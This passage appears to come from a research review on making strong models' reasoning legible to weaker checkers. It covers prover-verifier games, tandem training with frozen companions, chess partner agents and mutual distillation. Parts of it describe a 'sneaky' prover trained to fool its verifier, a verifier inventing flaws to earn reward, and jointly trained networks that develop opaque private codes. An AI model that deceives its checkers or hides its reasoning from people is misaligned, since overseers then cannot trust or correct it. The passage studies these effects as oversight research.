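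Kirchner and colleagues report that these solutions also fooled people more often, but the evidence comes from an earlier pilot that they call potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, with a limit of one minute per solution, and they judged the rounds in order over about a month. Practice could have raised their accuracy over that time and fatigue could have lowered it, so the trend is hard to interpret. The larger study tested whether people could catch the helpful prover's honest mistakes and included no sneaky solutions, so the paper's evidence on human soundness, meaning whether people can resist solutions written to deceive them, comes from the pilot alone.

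### How weak should the verifier be?

The researchers measured the gap between the two models by the computing power used in their initial training. The game worked similarly when the verifier had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It worked poorly when the gap was very large or very small.

With a verifier one ten-thousandth the prover's size, training became unstable, and the prover ended up weak and its solutions hard to read. One of its solutions to the problem about Shawna's father opens with several sentences about introducing "useful notations", turns the ages into dollars, and arrives at 385. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were again hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. The human ratings for the equal-size case also come from the pilot.

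Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work. When the two models are alike, the sneaky prover may easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Another possible reason follows from the gap in Theorem 1. A verifier as strong as the prover can work out many answers itself, so the prover has less need to explain them.

These limits may not be very precise. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute, then reused it for the other sizes. They say poor settings could explain the failures. They also tested no verifier sizes between a sixtieth and equal size in these runs, so the point where legibility starts to suffer is unknown. The window is also a ratio measured on easy problems. On research mathematics, a model with a thousandth of the prover's compute might do as badly as the smallest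 verifier did here.

### Repeats and harder problems

Kim and Lee repeated the ordinary game with open models as a comparison for their separate translator. Llama-2-7b was the prover and Qwen2-1.5B the verifier. They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, so that it could avoid that answer without first solving the problem, and rescaled the scores to speed up training. The helpful prover's accuracy again fell late in each round. They stopped in round four, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. These results support the account of how training unfolds, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

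*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tested whether the verifier needs to keep learning. Freezing it while the solver trained made its error rate climb and lowered results on all five benchmarks. But training both can create a loop, described in *$V_1$* (2026), in which the solver writes empty or obviously wrong answers because the verifier earns a high reward for rejecting them. Kirchner and colleagues avoid this loop by giving the prover no share in the verifier's reward.

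Researchers have also trained models by checking single steps rather than whole solutions. In *RL Tango* (2025), a solver and a verifier train in turns, and the solver receives the verifier's ratings of individual steps as well as a reward for the correct answer. *SPC* (2025) trains a critic using a "sneaky" model that rewrites one step of a correct solution. Another model tries several times to finish the solution from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as a real error if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. These examples show the critic where the reasoning went wrong, which a label on the final answer can't do.

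All this still requires known answers, at least during training. Many problems, including most proofs, have no short final answer to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for such problems in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs of competition problems as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. The prover then trained on the verifier's scores, with no answer key.

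The first verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. After they added its ratings to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its scores for proofs were no more accurate than before, which suggests that accuracy alone can't show whether a verifier's reasons are sound.

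As the prover improved, the verifier needed labels for harder proofs. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the third model to check whether the flaws it reported were real. If repeated attempts found no real flaw, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labelling. With a lot of computing power for search and revision, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human scored 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own verifier.

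However, DeepSeek's verifier was the same size as its prover, not a weaker companion. In each round the prover started from the verifier's weights, and the finished model did both jobs. Kirchner and colleagues got accurate but poorly legible solutions when their two models were equal in size. Shao and colleagues measured whether proofs were rigorous, as experts could judge, but did not test whether a weaker reader could follow them. Their work shows that a learned verifier can guide a prover on very hard problems without an answer key, but it leaves open whether a much smaller verifier could do the same.

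Formal proof checkers are another source of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks proofs in a strict formal language, to find the first step that fails in an ordinary written proof. A verifier then trains on the written steps and their labels, and runs without Lean after training. This verifier did better than one trained the same way on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human step labels. For science questions, where no such program exists, *Sci-CoE* (2026) has one model act as both solver and verifier, and after an initial stage the two roles improve each other without known answers. Without an outside standard, though, it is harder to tell whether the two roles have improved or have only learned to agree with each other.

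### Did the method change?

In the 2024 experiment, the verifier read the prover's chain of thought. The prover had no private scratchpad in which to solve the problem first, so if it needed that text to get its answers, the reward also put pressure on its method. Its written procedure was one coherent solution, whereas correctness-only training produced several muddled attempts.

That is some evidence for a change in strategy, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the starting model had already trained on human-written derivations, and its solutions were legible. The game may have preserved a human-like method that would have been lost in training for correctness alone, which is useful but easier than getting a model to abandon a non-human method. Second, grade-school problems leave little room for a different method. In OpenAI's published samples of the problem about Shawna's father,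 the visible method is the same before and after five rounds. The starting model multiplies 3 by 3 and then 9 by 5, in two lines. The later prover does the same multiplications and adds explanatory sentences such as "We start by calculating the age of Aliya."

Kirchner and colleagues did not alter the steps to see whether the answers changed, and their definition of legibility didn't require them to. The closest test comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained a small model and rewarded it for reasoning that another model could use. They deleted the final answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The small model earned a bonus if GPT-4o mini reached the same answer both times. The bonus did not depend on whether the small model used its own reasoning, but its answers generally came to depend more on that reasoning, as measured by cutting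 it short.

A reward from a reader can change how much a model relies on what it writes. The reader here was a strong model and the tasks were short puzzles, so the result may not carry over to weak verifiers or harder work. Yu and colleagues also worried that the model might earn the bonus by repeating the question in its reasoning, but they still found a gain after removing paraphrases of the question. Cutting text short shows that the model needed the missing part, but not that it used each step the way a reader would assume.

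Roytburg and colleagues suggest another check on prover-verifier games: measuring how much the prover's reasoning helps weaker models solve the problem themselves. A solution that merely looks right to a verifier may be of little use to a model that has to continue from partway through it.

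## What happens when the companion has to continue the work?

In tandem training, a capable model and a frozen companion take turns writing one solution, and the capable model is rewarded only if the joint solution is correct. A coin toss decides who writes next, so the capable model can't predict the handoffs or plan around them. If its steps leave the companion unable to carry on, more of the joint solutions fail, and training makes those steps rarer without anyone having to define a legible solution in advance.

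### A weak partner in chess

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in chess, where people who copy a strong program's move often can't follow it up. Their strong player was Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero that plays at a superhuman level. The companion was Maia, a program that imitates human players. This version learned from the games of players rated around 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of its users.

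They used two team games. In tag-team chess, a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other. In hand and brain, which people also play for fun, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. The opposing team was always Leela with a second copy of Maia, so the teams differed only in the strong partner. The researchers built three replacements for Leela:

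- The tree agent is Maia with the ability to search ahead, so its search follows the sort of moves Maia would play.
- The expector takes a few promising moves, works through every way the next two coin tosses could fall, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. It needs models of the other three players to do this.
- The attuned agent is Leela after further training on games between Leela-Maia teams.

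In tag-team chess, the expector's team took 66.5% of the points, the tree agent's 56.5% and the attuned agent's 55%, counting a draw as half a point. All three agents were much worse than Leela at ordinary chess, taking 14%, 0.5% and 12.5% respectively when they played against it without a partner. Their weakness didn't explain their success as partners, because Maia took only 7.5% in the strong partner's seat.

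To see how the agents were winning, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the mover's chance of victory. The expector gave away slightly more per move than Leela, 1.37 percentage points against 1.16. But its Maia gave away 3.37 points per move and the opposing Maia 4.21, so the expector was getting different results from two copies of the same weak player.

Some of that came from helping its partner and some from tricking the opponent. A version that only set traps for the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, while a version that only tried to help its own Maia scored 57%. The attuned agent, the only one of the three that learned from team games, showed no sign of improving its partner's next move. It tricked the opposing Maia a little, but most of its influence on the weak players seems to have come from steering the game over many moves. The tree agent did best in hand and brain,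 scoring 60%, although its choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse on average.

Language models can't raise their scores on a mathematics problem by tricking an opponent, because there isn't one. But the chess results are a warning that a team can improve even if the weak partner gets no better at following the strong one.

Copying also played a part. The attuned agent learned to predict both Maia's and Leela's moves. When the researchers trained another version on Leela's moves alone, using more games, it scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess but only 52% in tag-team chess. They suspect that learning Maia's moves had helped the attuned agent anticipate its partner during search.

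### Words in place of moves

West and colleagues applied the method to their two Llama-2 models, the specialist in school mathematics and the weaker general model. Both models receive the problem and the solution so far, and each predicts what comes next. At the start of each new word, a fair coin flip determines which model's prediction is added to the solution.

The specialist had learned from worked answers that repeat the calculation without units in double angle brackets after an equals sign, as in `$14 / $2 = «14/2=7»7`. The general model doesn't write this way. Before tandem training, 99% of the specialist's solutions contained the brackets, and within 20 updates none did. Reinforcement learning on solutions that the specialist wrote alone left the figure at 99%, so the brackets disappeared because of the companion.

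By then accuracy had fallen from 39% to 33%, compared with the companion's 24%, and it later settled at around 30%. Most of this loss probably came from the training method rather than from making the work legible, because training the specialist alone with the same method also lowered its accuracy, from 40% to 34%. The method trained the model only on correct solutions, which West and colleagues think gradually adapted it to easier problems. When they also trained it to be less likely to produce the text of failed solutions, accuracy stayed at about 40% and the brackets still vanished.

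Another weakness of the main runs was that each update made every word of a successful solution more likely, including the companion's. The companion never used brackets, so the model could have learned to drop them by imitation, whether or not they confused anyone. The variant gave the companion's words only a fifth of the weight, which makes imitation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

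The researchers also used companions that worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The specialist still received its questions in English, but it began to answer in the companion's language. It stopped answering in English within 50 updates with the German, French and Serbian companions, and within 80 with the Bulgarian one.

In another set of runs, both partners were general models, each working in a different language. The trained model went through a phase of writing in English, even when neither partner worked in it. Early joint solutions mixed the two languages, and the models tended to slip into English, in which they were more often correct. But the frozen companion kept starting in its own language, and the trained model eventually adopted that language.

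Notation and language are surface features. Suppose someone buys $8 of green lettuce and $6 of red, at $2 a pound. A model can add 8 and 6 and divide by 2 in English or in German, with or without brackets. West and colleagues measured notation, language and accuracy, and all three could be the same whether the model had changed only its wording or its method as well. The brackets may have helped with the calculation, since they restate it cleanly just before the result. But accuracy held up without them in the improved variant, so the model evidently didn't need them. As in the prover-verifier experiment, the grade-school problems could be solved in few different ways.

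A model that adapts to a weaker partner can change its approach as well as its wording. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), pairs of models solved mazes together without any special training. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In a sample exchange that GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 partly copied its partner's format. It also stopped trying to work out the whole map and looked only for the next good move. One exchange can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a model may become easier to work with by adopting a worse method.

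### A companion from before training

Jiao and colleagues applied tandem training to harder problems, using a more standard form of reinforcement learning. Their capable model and companion begin as identical copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The companion stays frozen while the other copy trains on about 40,000 competition problems. Any difference between them therefore arises during training, and the companion still writes the way the model did beforehand.

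A coin toss at each word again decides who writes it, partly because a model with longer turns could avoid handoffs by not ending its sentences. Mathematical expressions can also run on for a long time without a space. The researchers therefore added another toss whenever 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) had gone by without one. The pair writes eight solutions to each problem, and each solution scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage, A, is that score minus the average of the eight, divided by a measure of their spread. Leaving out some standard safeguards that keep each update small, training minimises

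loss = −Σ A × log π(token | problem and text so far)

Here π is the probability that the capable model gives to a token, and the sum covers only the tokens it wrote itself. Lowering the loss makes those tokens more likely in solutions with a positive advantage and less likely in those with a negative one. If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25, so before the division each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The companion's words affect the score, but the capable model doesn't learn to reproduce them, which removes the direct imitation in West and colleagues' main runs. When a mistake by the companion lowers the score, the lower score also counts against the capable model's words in that solution. Over many solutions, the capable model becomes less likely to write words that tend to come before such mistakes.

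For comparison, Jiao and colleagues trained another copy with the same reward and update rule but no companion. They tested both models alone on four sets of mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right. The tandem-trained model solved 54.85% and the other 55.56%. Each score has an error of about two points, so any loss in accuracy from tandem training was too small to detect.

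The researchers then had each model share the work with the companion, alternating after every reasoning step instead of every word. The pair with the tandem-trained model solved 54.74%, and the pair with the ordinary model solved 52.40%. Handoff robustness, the pair's score divided by the model's solo score, was 99.8% after tandem training and 94.3% after ordinary training.

The second figure is already high. Ordinary training hadn't made this model very hard to work with, so tandem training had little to repair. The two pairs were 2.3 points apart, about the size of the error on each score. A more sensitive problem-by-problem comparison, on three of the four problem sets combined, put tandem training 1.9 points ahead, a lead that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). With eight attempts per problem, the lead was 3.1 points under strict alternation and 1.6 points when a coin toss after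 each step decided who continued. The benefit is probably real but modest.

### How well the companion predicts the text

Jiao and colleagues also measured how surprising the companion finds text that the capable model has written alone. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the companion gives it, so less likely tokens have higher surprisal. The average was 0.129 for the ordinary model and 0.118 for the tandem-trained one, a drop of 8.6%. This is roughly equivalent to the companion giving each token a probability of 89% instead of 88%.

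The drop was 17% on one set of problems, but there was none on AIME, an invitational math exam for American students. Yet tandem training helped the pair most on AIME, with a lead of 6.6 points over eight attempts. A companion can evidently become better at continuing a solution without becoming better at predicting its words.

Token overlap compares the models' full predictions at each point. Suppose the capable model gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "thus" 0.3, while the companion gives each 0.5. Adding up the smaller probability for each word gives an overlap of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Overlap with the companion averaged 95.7% for the ordinary model and 97.2% for the tandem-trained one.

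The companion predicted the tandem-trained model's next words better than it predicted the ordinary model's, even though the tandem-trained model was less certain about its own next words than the ordinary model was. The tandem-trained model's text was therefore not simply more predictable for any reader.

Much of the visible difference is in presentation. Ordinary training added headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while the tandem-trained model used more phrases that connect one step to the next. The companion already often used some of these phrases, such as "This gives", and tandem training preserved them while ordinary training made them rarer. The drop in surprisal at the start of a reasoning step came almost entirely from steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works", rather than steps that make sense in isolation. The tandem-trained model may be showing more clearly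 how each step follows from the last, or it may just have kept the companion's usual ways of starting a sentence.

Jiao and colleagues do give one example that is closer to a difference in method. On an AIME problem, the ordinary model repeatedly guessed an intermediate value before working out that it cancelled. A single example can't show whether tandem training makes such detours less common.

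### Stopping sooner, or penalising drift

Models tend to drift further from their starting point the longer they train. The tandem-trained model had trained for 120 steps and the ordinary model for 200, so the difference in length could explain part of the result. Jiao and colleagues therefore also tested the ordinary model at step 120. They compared both methods with ordinary training plus a penalty for drifting from the companion's predictions. The results were:

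| Training | Solved alone | Solved with companion | Handoff robustness | Companion's surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, step 200 | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary, step 120 | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Drift penalty, weight 0.001 | 55.24% | 52.09% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| Drift penalty, weight 0.1 | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem, step 120 | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

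At step 120, the ordinary model was slightly more predictable to the companion than the tandem-trained one. Stopping ordinary training early would have lowered surprisal just as much, though it would also have lowered solo accuracy by about 2.4 points. The tandem-trained model was 1.7 points more accurate alone than the ordinary model at the same step, but that difference is within the error. Handoff robustness is therefore the main evidence for tandem training, because stopping early barely improved it. Running two models also makes each step slower. The tandem-trained model took 9.4 hours to reach step 120, while the ordinary one reached step 200 in 7.8 hours.

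The stronger drift penalty raised handoff robustness to 98%, but that is a percentage of a much lower solo score, and the pair solved fewer problems than any other pair in the table. Handoff robustness means little without the solo score, because a model that does badly alone has a smaller score to lose in a handoff.

The penalty compares the models' predictions at every word of a solution that the capable model writes alone, so it can penalise replacing "so" with "thus" as heavily as skipping a step the companion needs. Tandem training does not penalise a new word choice if the pair still reaches the answer. Jiao and colleagues also cite evidence that some of the skill gained in reinforcement learning depends on the words where a model departs furthest from its original predictions, so penalising every departure is likely to remove some skill. But they tried only two penalty weights, one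 a hundred times the other, and a weight in between might come closer to the tandem result.

### What a successful handoff can mean

Jiao and colleagues caution that success under handoffs doesn't establish that the companion understands the capable model's reasoning. The companion may have followed the earlier steps and built on them, but the pair could also succeed through division of labour, error correction or partly independent reasoning.

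The two models can easily divide the work when each turn lasts one word. The capable model can write the words that decide the solution, while the companion writes the words that almost any model would write next. The overlap is 96% even after ordinary training, so which model writes a given word often makes little difference. Dividing the work is harder when each turn is a whole reasoning step, as in the handoff test, though some steps only restate the problem or do simple arithmetic.

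In error correction, the capable model repairs the companion's mistake on the next turn. Tandem training would reward a model for getting better at this even if its own reasoning became no easier to follow. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) separates the ability to recover from the ability to use a partner's work. One test inserts misleading reasoning into a model's solution and checks whether the model recovers. The other inserts helpful reasoning and checks whether the model benefits. A tandem study could give the first test to the capable model before and after training to see whether it has learned to repair mistakes. It could give the second to the frozen companion to see whether the companion benefits more from text the capable model wrote after training than from text it wrote before.

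The companion may also be solving the problem by itself. It is the same model as it was before training and can already solve some of these problems, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it used the work it was given.

A single handoff removes some of these possibilities. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) had the capable model write a solution alone, then cut the solution off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through. A smaller, frozen companion model then finished it. The capable model earned one reward if its own answer was right and another, ten times as large in the main runs, if the companion's was. The capable model wrote nothing after the handoff, so it couldn't fix the companion's mistakes.

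With Qwen models, the new method gave 77.0% accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. With Llama models, it gave 45.0%, compared with 50.0%. But when each model made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, the new method did better in both families, by 84.2% to 82.2% with Qwen and 63.4% to 59.8% with Llama. The Llama model trained with the new method was wrong more often on single attempts, but its most common answer was right on more problems.

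Lee and colleagues also tracked ordinary training, without the companion's reward. Late in that training, the smaller model became worse at finishing the capable model's solutions, although the capable model's own accuracy stayed about the same. Tandem training is meant to prevent this sort of drift, but the drift doesn't happen everywhere. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models' written reasoning more consistent in its effect on other models.

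Weak models can often use a stronger model's reasoning without special training. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model improved quickly on AIME problems when it received part of a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning, and it solved problems that it usually couldn't solve alone. A companion method therefore has to improve on the help that the capable model's reasoning already gives.

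The companion may also finish correctly only because it was shown the answer. If it sees 90% of a solution, it may just have to copy the result. Roytburg and colleagues included a measure to catch this, based on the point in the reasoning at which the weaker model gets the answer right. The measure penalizes models that put the answer in the first step. Lee and colleagues found that their method kept a large advantage even when the companion saw only the first 10% to 30% of a solution. They credit this to more informative early reasoning, but a model that had learned to state its answer sooner would show the same pattern.

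### A different partner

All of these methods adapt the capable model to a particular companion, and a human reader may be very different from it. Hamade and colleagues tested a change of companion in chess by replacing Maia with Stockfish, a conventional chess program, weakened to Maia's level. The expector and attuned agents designed for Maia scored only 44% with the new partner, so they had adapted to Maia's style as well as its skill.

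Performance also dropped with a stronger partner that had a similar style. When paired with a Maia that imitated players rated 1900, the tree agent designed for the 1100 version fell from 56.5% to 41.5%. The researchers suggest that such agents took risks to set traps, which stronger players don't fall for.

The choice of companion also mattered in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and in one comparison, belonging to the same model family mattered more than size. The capable Qwen model reached 77.6% accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen companion, slightly higher than with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen companion. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama companion, it reached only 74.0%, lower than with ordinary training.

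More recent work suggests that some collaborative skill does carry over to new partners. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model in a team with three frozen partners and rewarded it for the team's answer. The trained model was the best collaborator in 21 of 24 settings, and its gains carried over to a team of leading commercial models it had never trained with. Training for solo correctness sometimes improved the model's own performance but made the team worse, much as the best chess player was not the best partner. But all three frozen partners were larger than the model in training. A strong partner may cope with text that a weak reader couldn't follow, so these results are about teamwork more than legibility.

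None of the three tandem studies tested people. The closest human evidence comes from *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, where people tended to prefer explanations that had consistent effects across models. That is encouraging for using models as stand-ins for people, but people can prefer an explanation without being able to continue it or find its mistakes.

Jiao and colleagues suggest training with a varied pool of companions, or with companions that match particular levels of human skill. Chess already has the second kind, because Maia learned from tens of millions of games by players of known strength. Hamade and colleagues also tried the expector with models of 23 individual players. To predict each player's moves, the expector used only the general Maia closest to that player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of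 the 23 models. Jiao and colleagues say that general-purpose language models do not yet have comparable stand-ins for people.

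## What happens when the two models learn from each other?

The tandem studies kept the companion frozen, so only the capable model could adapt. In mutual learning, both models train at once, and each model's loss includes a penalty for disagreeing with the other's predictions. The capable model might then learn to use methods that the companion can also learn. But because the companion also changes, the two could come to agree without either becoming easier for a person to follow.

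### Two networks that imitate each other

Mutual learning grew out of distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger one (the teacher) that has already finished training. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, instead trained two networks together from scratch. The main task was to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Each network gives every category a probability. If p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities, their losses are

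L₁ = C₁ + KL(p₂ ‖ p₁)

L₂ = C₂ + KL(p₁ ‖ p₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the usual penalties for giving the right category a low probability. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(p₂ ‖ p₁) = Σ p₂ × log(p₂ / p₁)

The sum runs over the categories. Suppose network 2 gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog, while network 1 gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The cat term is zero because both networks give cat the same probability. The fox term is 0.2 × log 2, or 0.139, and the dog term is 0.1 × log 0.5, or −0.069, so the penalty for network 1 is about 0.07. Network 1 can remove the penalty by raising its fox probability to 0.2 and lowering its dog probability to 0.1. In the joint objective, the companion term is minus the divergence, and λ is 1.

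Here is how accurate the networks were after training alone and after training in pairs:

| Pair (millions of weights) | Network 1, alone → paired | Network 2, alone → paired |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 (0.5) and a second ResNet-32 | 68.99% → 71.19% | 68.99% → 70.75% |
| Wide ResNet (36.5) and ResNet-32 (0.5) | 78.69% → 78.96% | 68.99% → 70.73% |
| Wide ResNet (36.5) and MobileNet (3.3) | 78.69% → 80.28% | 73.65% → 77.39% |
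| Wide ResNet (36.5) and a second Wide ResNet | 78.69% → 80.28% | 78.69% → 80.08% |

Training with a weaker partner didn't hurt the largest network, and sometimes helped it. The network gained 1.59 points with a partner an eleventh of its size. With the smallest partner it gained 0.27 points, which may be noise.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to information the correct label lacks. For a photograph of a cat, the label gives only the correct class, while the partner's probabilities also include its estimate that a fox is more likely than a dog. After mutual learning, ResNet-32 spread its probabilities much more widely (an average entropy of 1.71, against 0.26 for the network trained alone). In another test, random noise in the weights did less damage to a mutually trained network. The researchers measured accuracy, outputs and stability, but didn't examine how either network reached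 its answers, and image classifiers of this kind don't produce written reasoning that a person could check.

### Copies that learn in parallel

*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) uses much the same idea to speed up training. Its method, codistillation, trains several copies of one network in parallel, and each copy also learns to match the average prediction of the others. The matching term stays off at first so that the copies remain different for longer. Two copies of a language model trained this way on web text reached the ordinary model's best error in half as many steps.

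Most of that gain depended on giving the copies different text. When both trained on the same text, codistillation was only slightly better than ordinary training. *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for two copies of a small Llama model. Trained on the same mix of tasks, the copies scored 22.50 and 22.45, a little below the 22.83 of a model trained alone. Trained on different mixes, they scored 24.07 and 23.92, both higher than the models trained alone.

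Codistillation also makes a network's outputs more reproducible. Two training runs of the same network can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. For a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues found that retraining changed the predicted probability by 0.029 on average without codistillation and by 0.019 with it.

In codistillation, the models exchange only predictions because comparing two networks' weights one by one is meaningless. If two units inside a network swap places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before. An output such as "cat", however, means the same thing in both networks. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) states the aim as models that represent the same function without necessarily having the same parameters. Codistillation therefore puts no direct pressure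 on the models to work the same way internally.

The 2018 study also weakened one of the claims for mutual learning. Zhang and colleagues had reported that ResNet-32 reached about 70.7% accuracy when it trained alongside the Wide ResNet, but only 69.5% when it learned from one that was already trained. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues reproduced the 69.5% with a teacher that had nearly memorised its training photographs. With a different saved version of the teacher, ordinary distillation also reached 70.7%, so training together had no special benefit, at least for the small network.

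### Does matching outputs mean matching functions?

Two models that agree on every input compute the same function, but they may use different procedures. For example, one program can decide whether a whole number is even by looking at its last digit, while another divides the number by two and checks the remainder. Researchers can test only some inputs, so they usually don't know whether two models agree on all of them.

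Even a student trained only to match its teacher's outputs may not match them closely. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students this way, using the same design for student and teacher. On handwritten digits, the student gave the same answer as its teacher over 99% of the time. On the 100-category photographs, it agreed on fewer than 80% of new examples, even with many extra training images. The student had enough capacity, because the teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement, but training didn't find that solution.

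A smaller network agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and 83% after 5,000. Agreement jumped to nearly 100% when the student started from a blend of the teacher's finished weights (37.5%) and random weights (62.5%), but a student that started with 25% or less of the teacher's weights settled on a different solution. This effect of starting weights probably helps explain why Jiao and colleagues' two models, which began as identical copies, still overlapped so closely after ordinary training.

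Stanton and colleagues also compared the students' internal activity with the teacher's, using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Students that started from the teacher's initial weights scored up to 0.012 higher than students that started from random weights, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Both groups' outputs agreed with the teacher's about 77% of the time.

High agreement can also arise without imitation. A network that is right 75% of the time and another that is right 95% of the time must agree on at least 70% of examples, since they can be wrong on at most 30% between them. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on an independent teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Any claim that training drew a capable model towards its companion needs a similar control, such as a capable model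 trained with a different companion.

More recently, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on smaller datasets, students that matched their teachers more closely also gained more accuracy. No student matched its teacher perfectly, and the study compared only their outputs.

### Teachers trained for their students

In distillation, the teacher normally finishes training before a student starts learning from it. In *Learning Student-Friendly Teacher Networks for Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Cha and colleagues (2021) changed the teacher's training so that a student could learn from the teacher more easily.

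Both networks are divided into blocks of layers. The output of the teacher's first block goes to its second block, but a copy also goes through a small adapter into the later blocks of a student network. This student branch classifies the image from the teacher's intermediate output. Another branch starts after the teacher's second block. The training loss combines the teacher's errors, the branches' errors and the divergence between their predictions. When a branch does badly, the update changes the teacher's early blocks as well as the branch. The method somewhat resembles tandem training, except that the handoff takes place inside the network and the student trains too.

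After this stage the branches are no longer needed, and a new student learns from the finished teacher by ordinary distillation. Across eight pairs of networks and 12 distillation methods, students of these teachers were 1.58 points more accurate on average than students of standard ones. The weight on the divergence, which acts like λ, had a large effect. These are averages over four pairs:

| Weight on divergence | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
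|---|---|---|
| Standard teacher | 77.78% | 74.60% |
| 1 | 79.46% | 76.07% |
| 3 | 78.48% | 76.71% |
| 6 | 77.48% | 76.43% |
| 10 | 74.14% | 74.87% |

A low weight helped both networks. At a weight of 10, the teacher lost 3.6 points, but its students did slightly better than those of the more accurate standard teacher.

The teacher's internal features almost certainly changed, since the branches' errors directly updated the layers that produce them. But the published measurements are indirect. For one pair, the average CKA between teacher and student after distillation rose from 0.89 to 0.96, and the divergence between their predictions fell by more than half. These figures compare the teacher with its student, so they don't show how far the teacher's features had moved from a standard teacher's, or in what direction.

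Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a standard teacher that had already been trained, this time with student branches, and its students did almost as well as those of a teacher trained with branches throughout. Comparing that teacher before and after fine-tuning would have been a cleaner test, because it would separate the effect of the student from the ordinary differences between training runs, but they report no such comparison. Even with that comparison, features that suit a small image network may mean nothing to a person.

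### Why the order of training matters

Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, did test people. They studied a teacher network that is given a concept and has to convey it to a student network by choosing examples. At each step the teacher receives the student's latest guess and picks the next example. Both networks share the objective of bringing the student's guess as close as possible to the truth.

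The researchers trained the teacher and student in two ways. In joint training, both networks updated together. In staged training, the student first learned from random examples of each concept. The researchers then froze the student's weights while the teacher learned which examples worked best on it.

One concept was a rectangle, which the teacher had to convey with two points. Suppose its lower left corner is at (1, 2) and its upper right corner is at (7, 5). A staged teacher learns to give points close to two opposite corners, as human teachers tend to. A jointly trained teacher could instead send (2, 7) and (5, 1). Both points lie outside the rectangle, but they contain the same four numbers in a different order, and a student that trained with this teacher could restore the original order. The jointly trained teacher-student pairs in the experiment recovered the rectangle from two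 points, but the researchers could find no clear relation between the points and the rectangle.

Such codes can't develop with the staged student. It has seen only random points from inside rectangles, so it has learned to guess a rectangle that contains every point it receives. It won't decode a scrambled message, because its training never gave the scrambling a meaning. The teacher can succeed only by using the meaning that examples already have, and the most informative points inside a rectangle are its corners. The student is trained before the teacher, much as the verifier in a prover-verifier game has to commit before the prover.

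The same thing happened with other concepts. In one task, images varied in size, colour, shape and border, and a concept such as "red" fixed only some of these. A staged teacher taught "red" with a large borderless red square and a small red circle with a border, which have only their colour in common. It chose pairs that shared only the required properties 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random pairs, and a jointly trained teacher never did. In another task, the concepts were groups of animals. An orangutan and a siamang are a good pair for teaching "ape" because no narrower group contains both. The staged teacher always picked pairs of this kind, while the jointly trained one did so at most 20% of the time, less often than chance.

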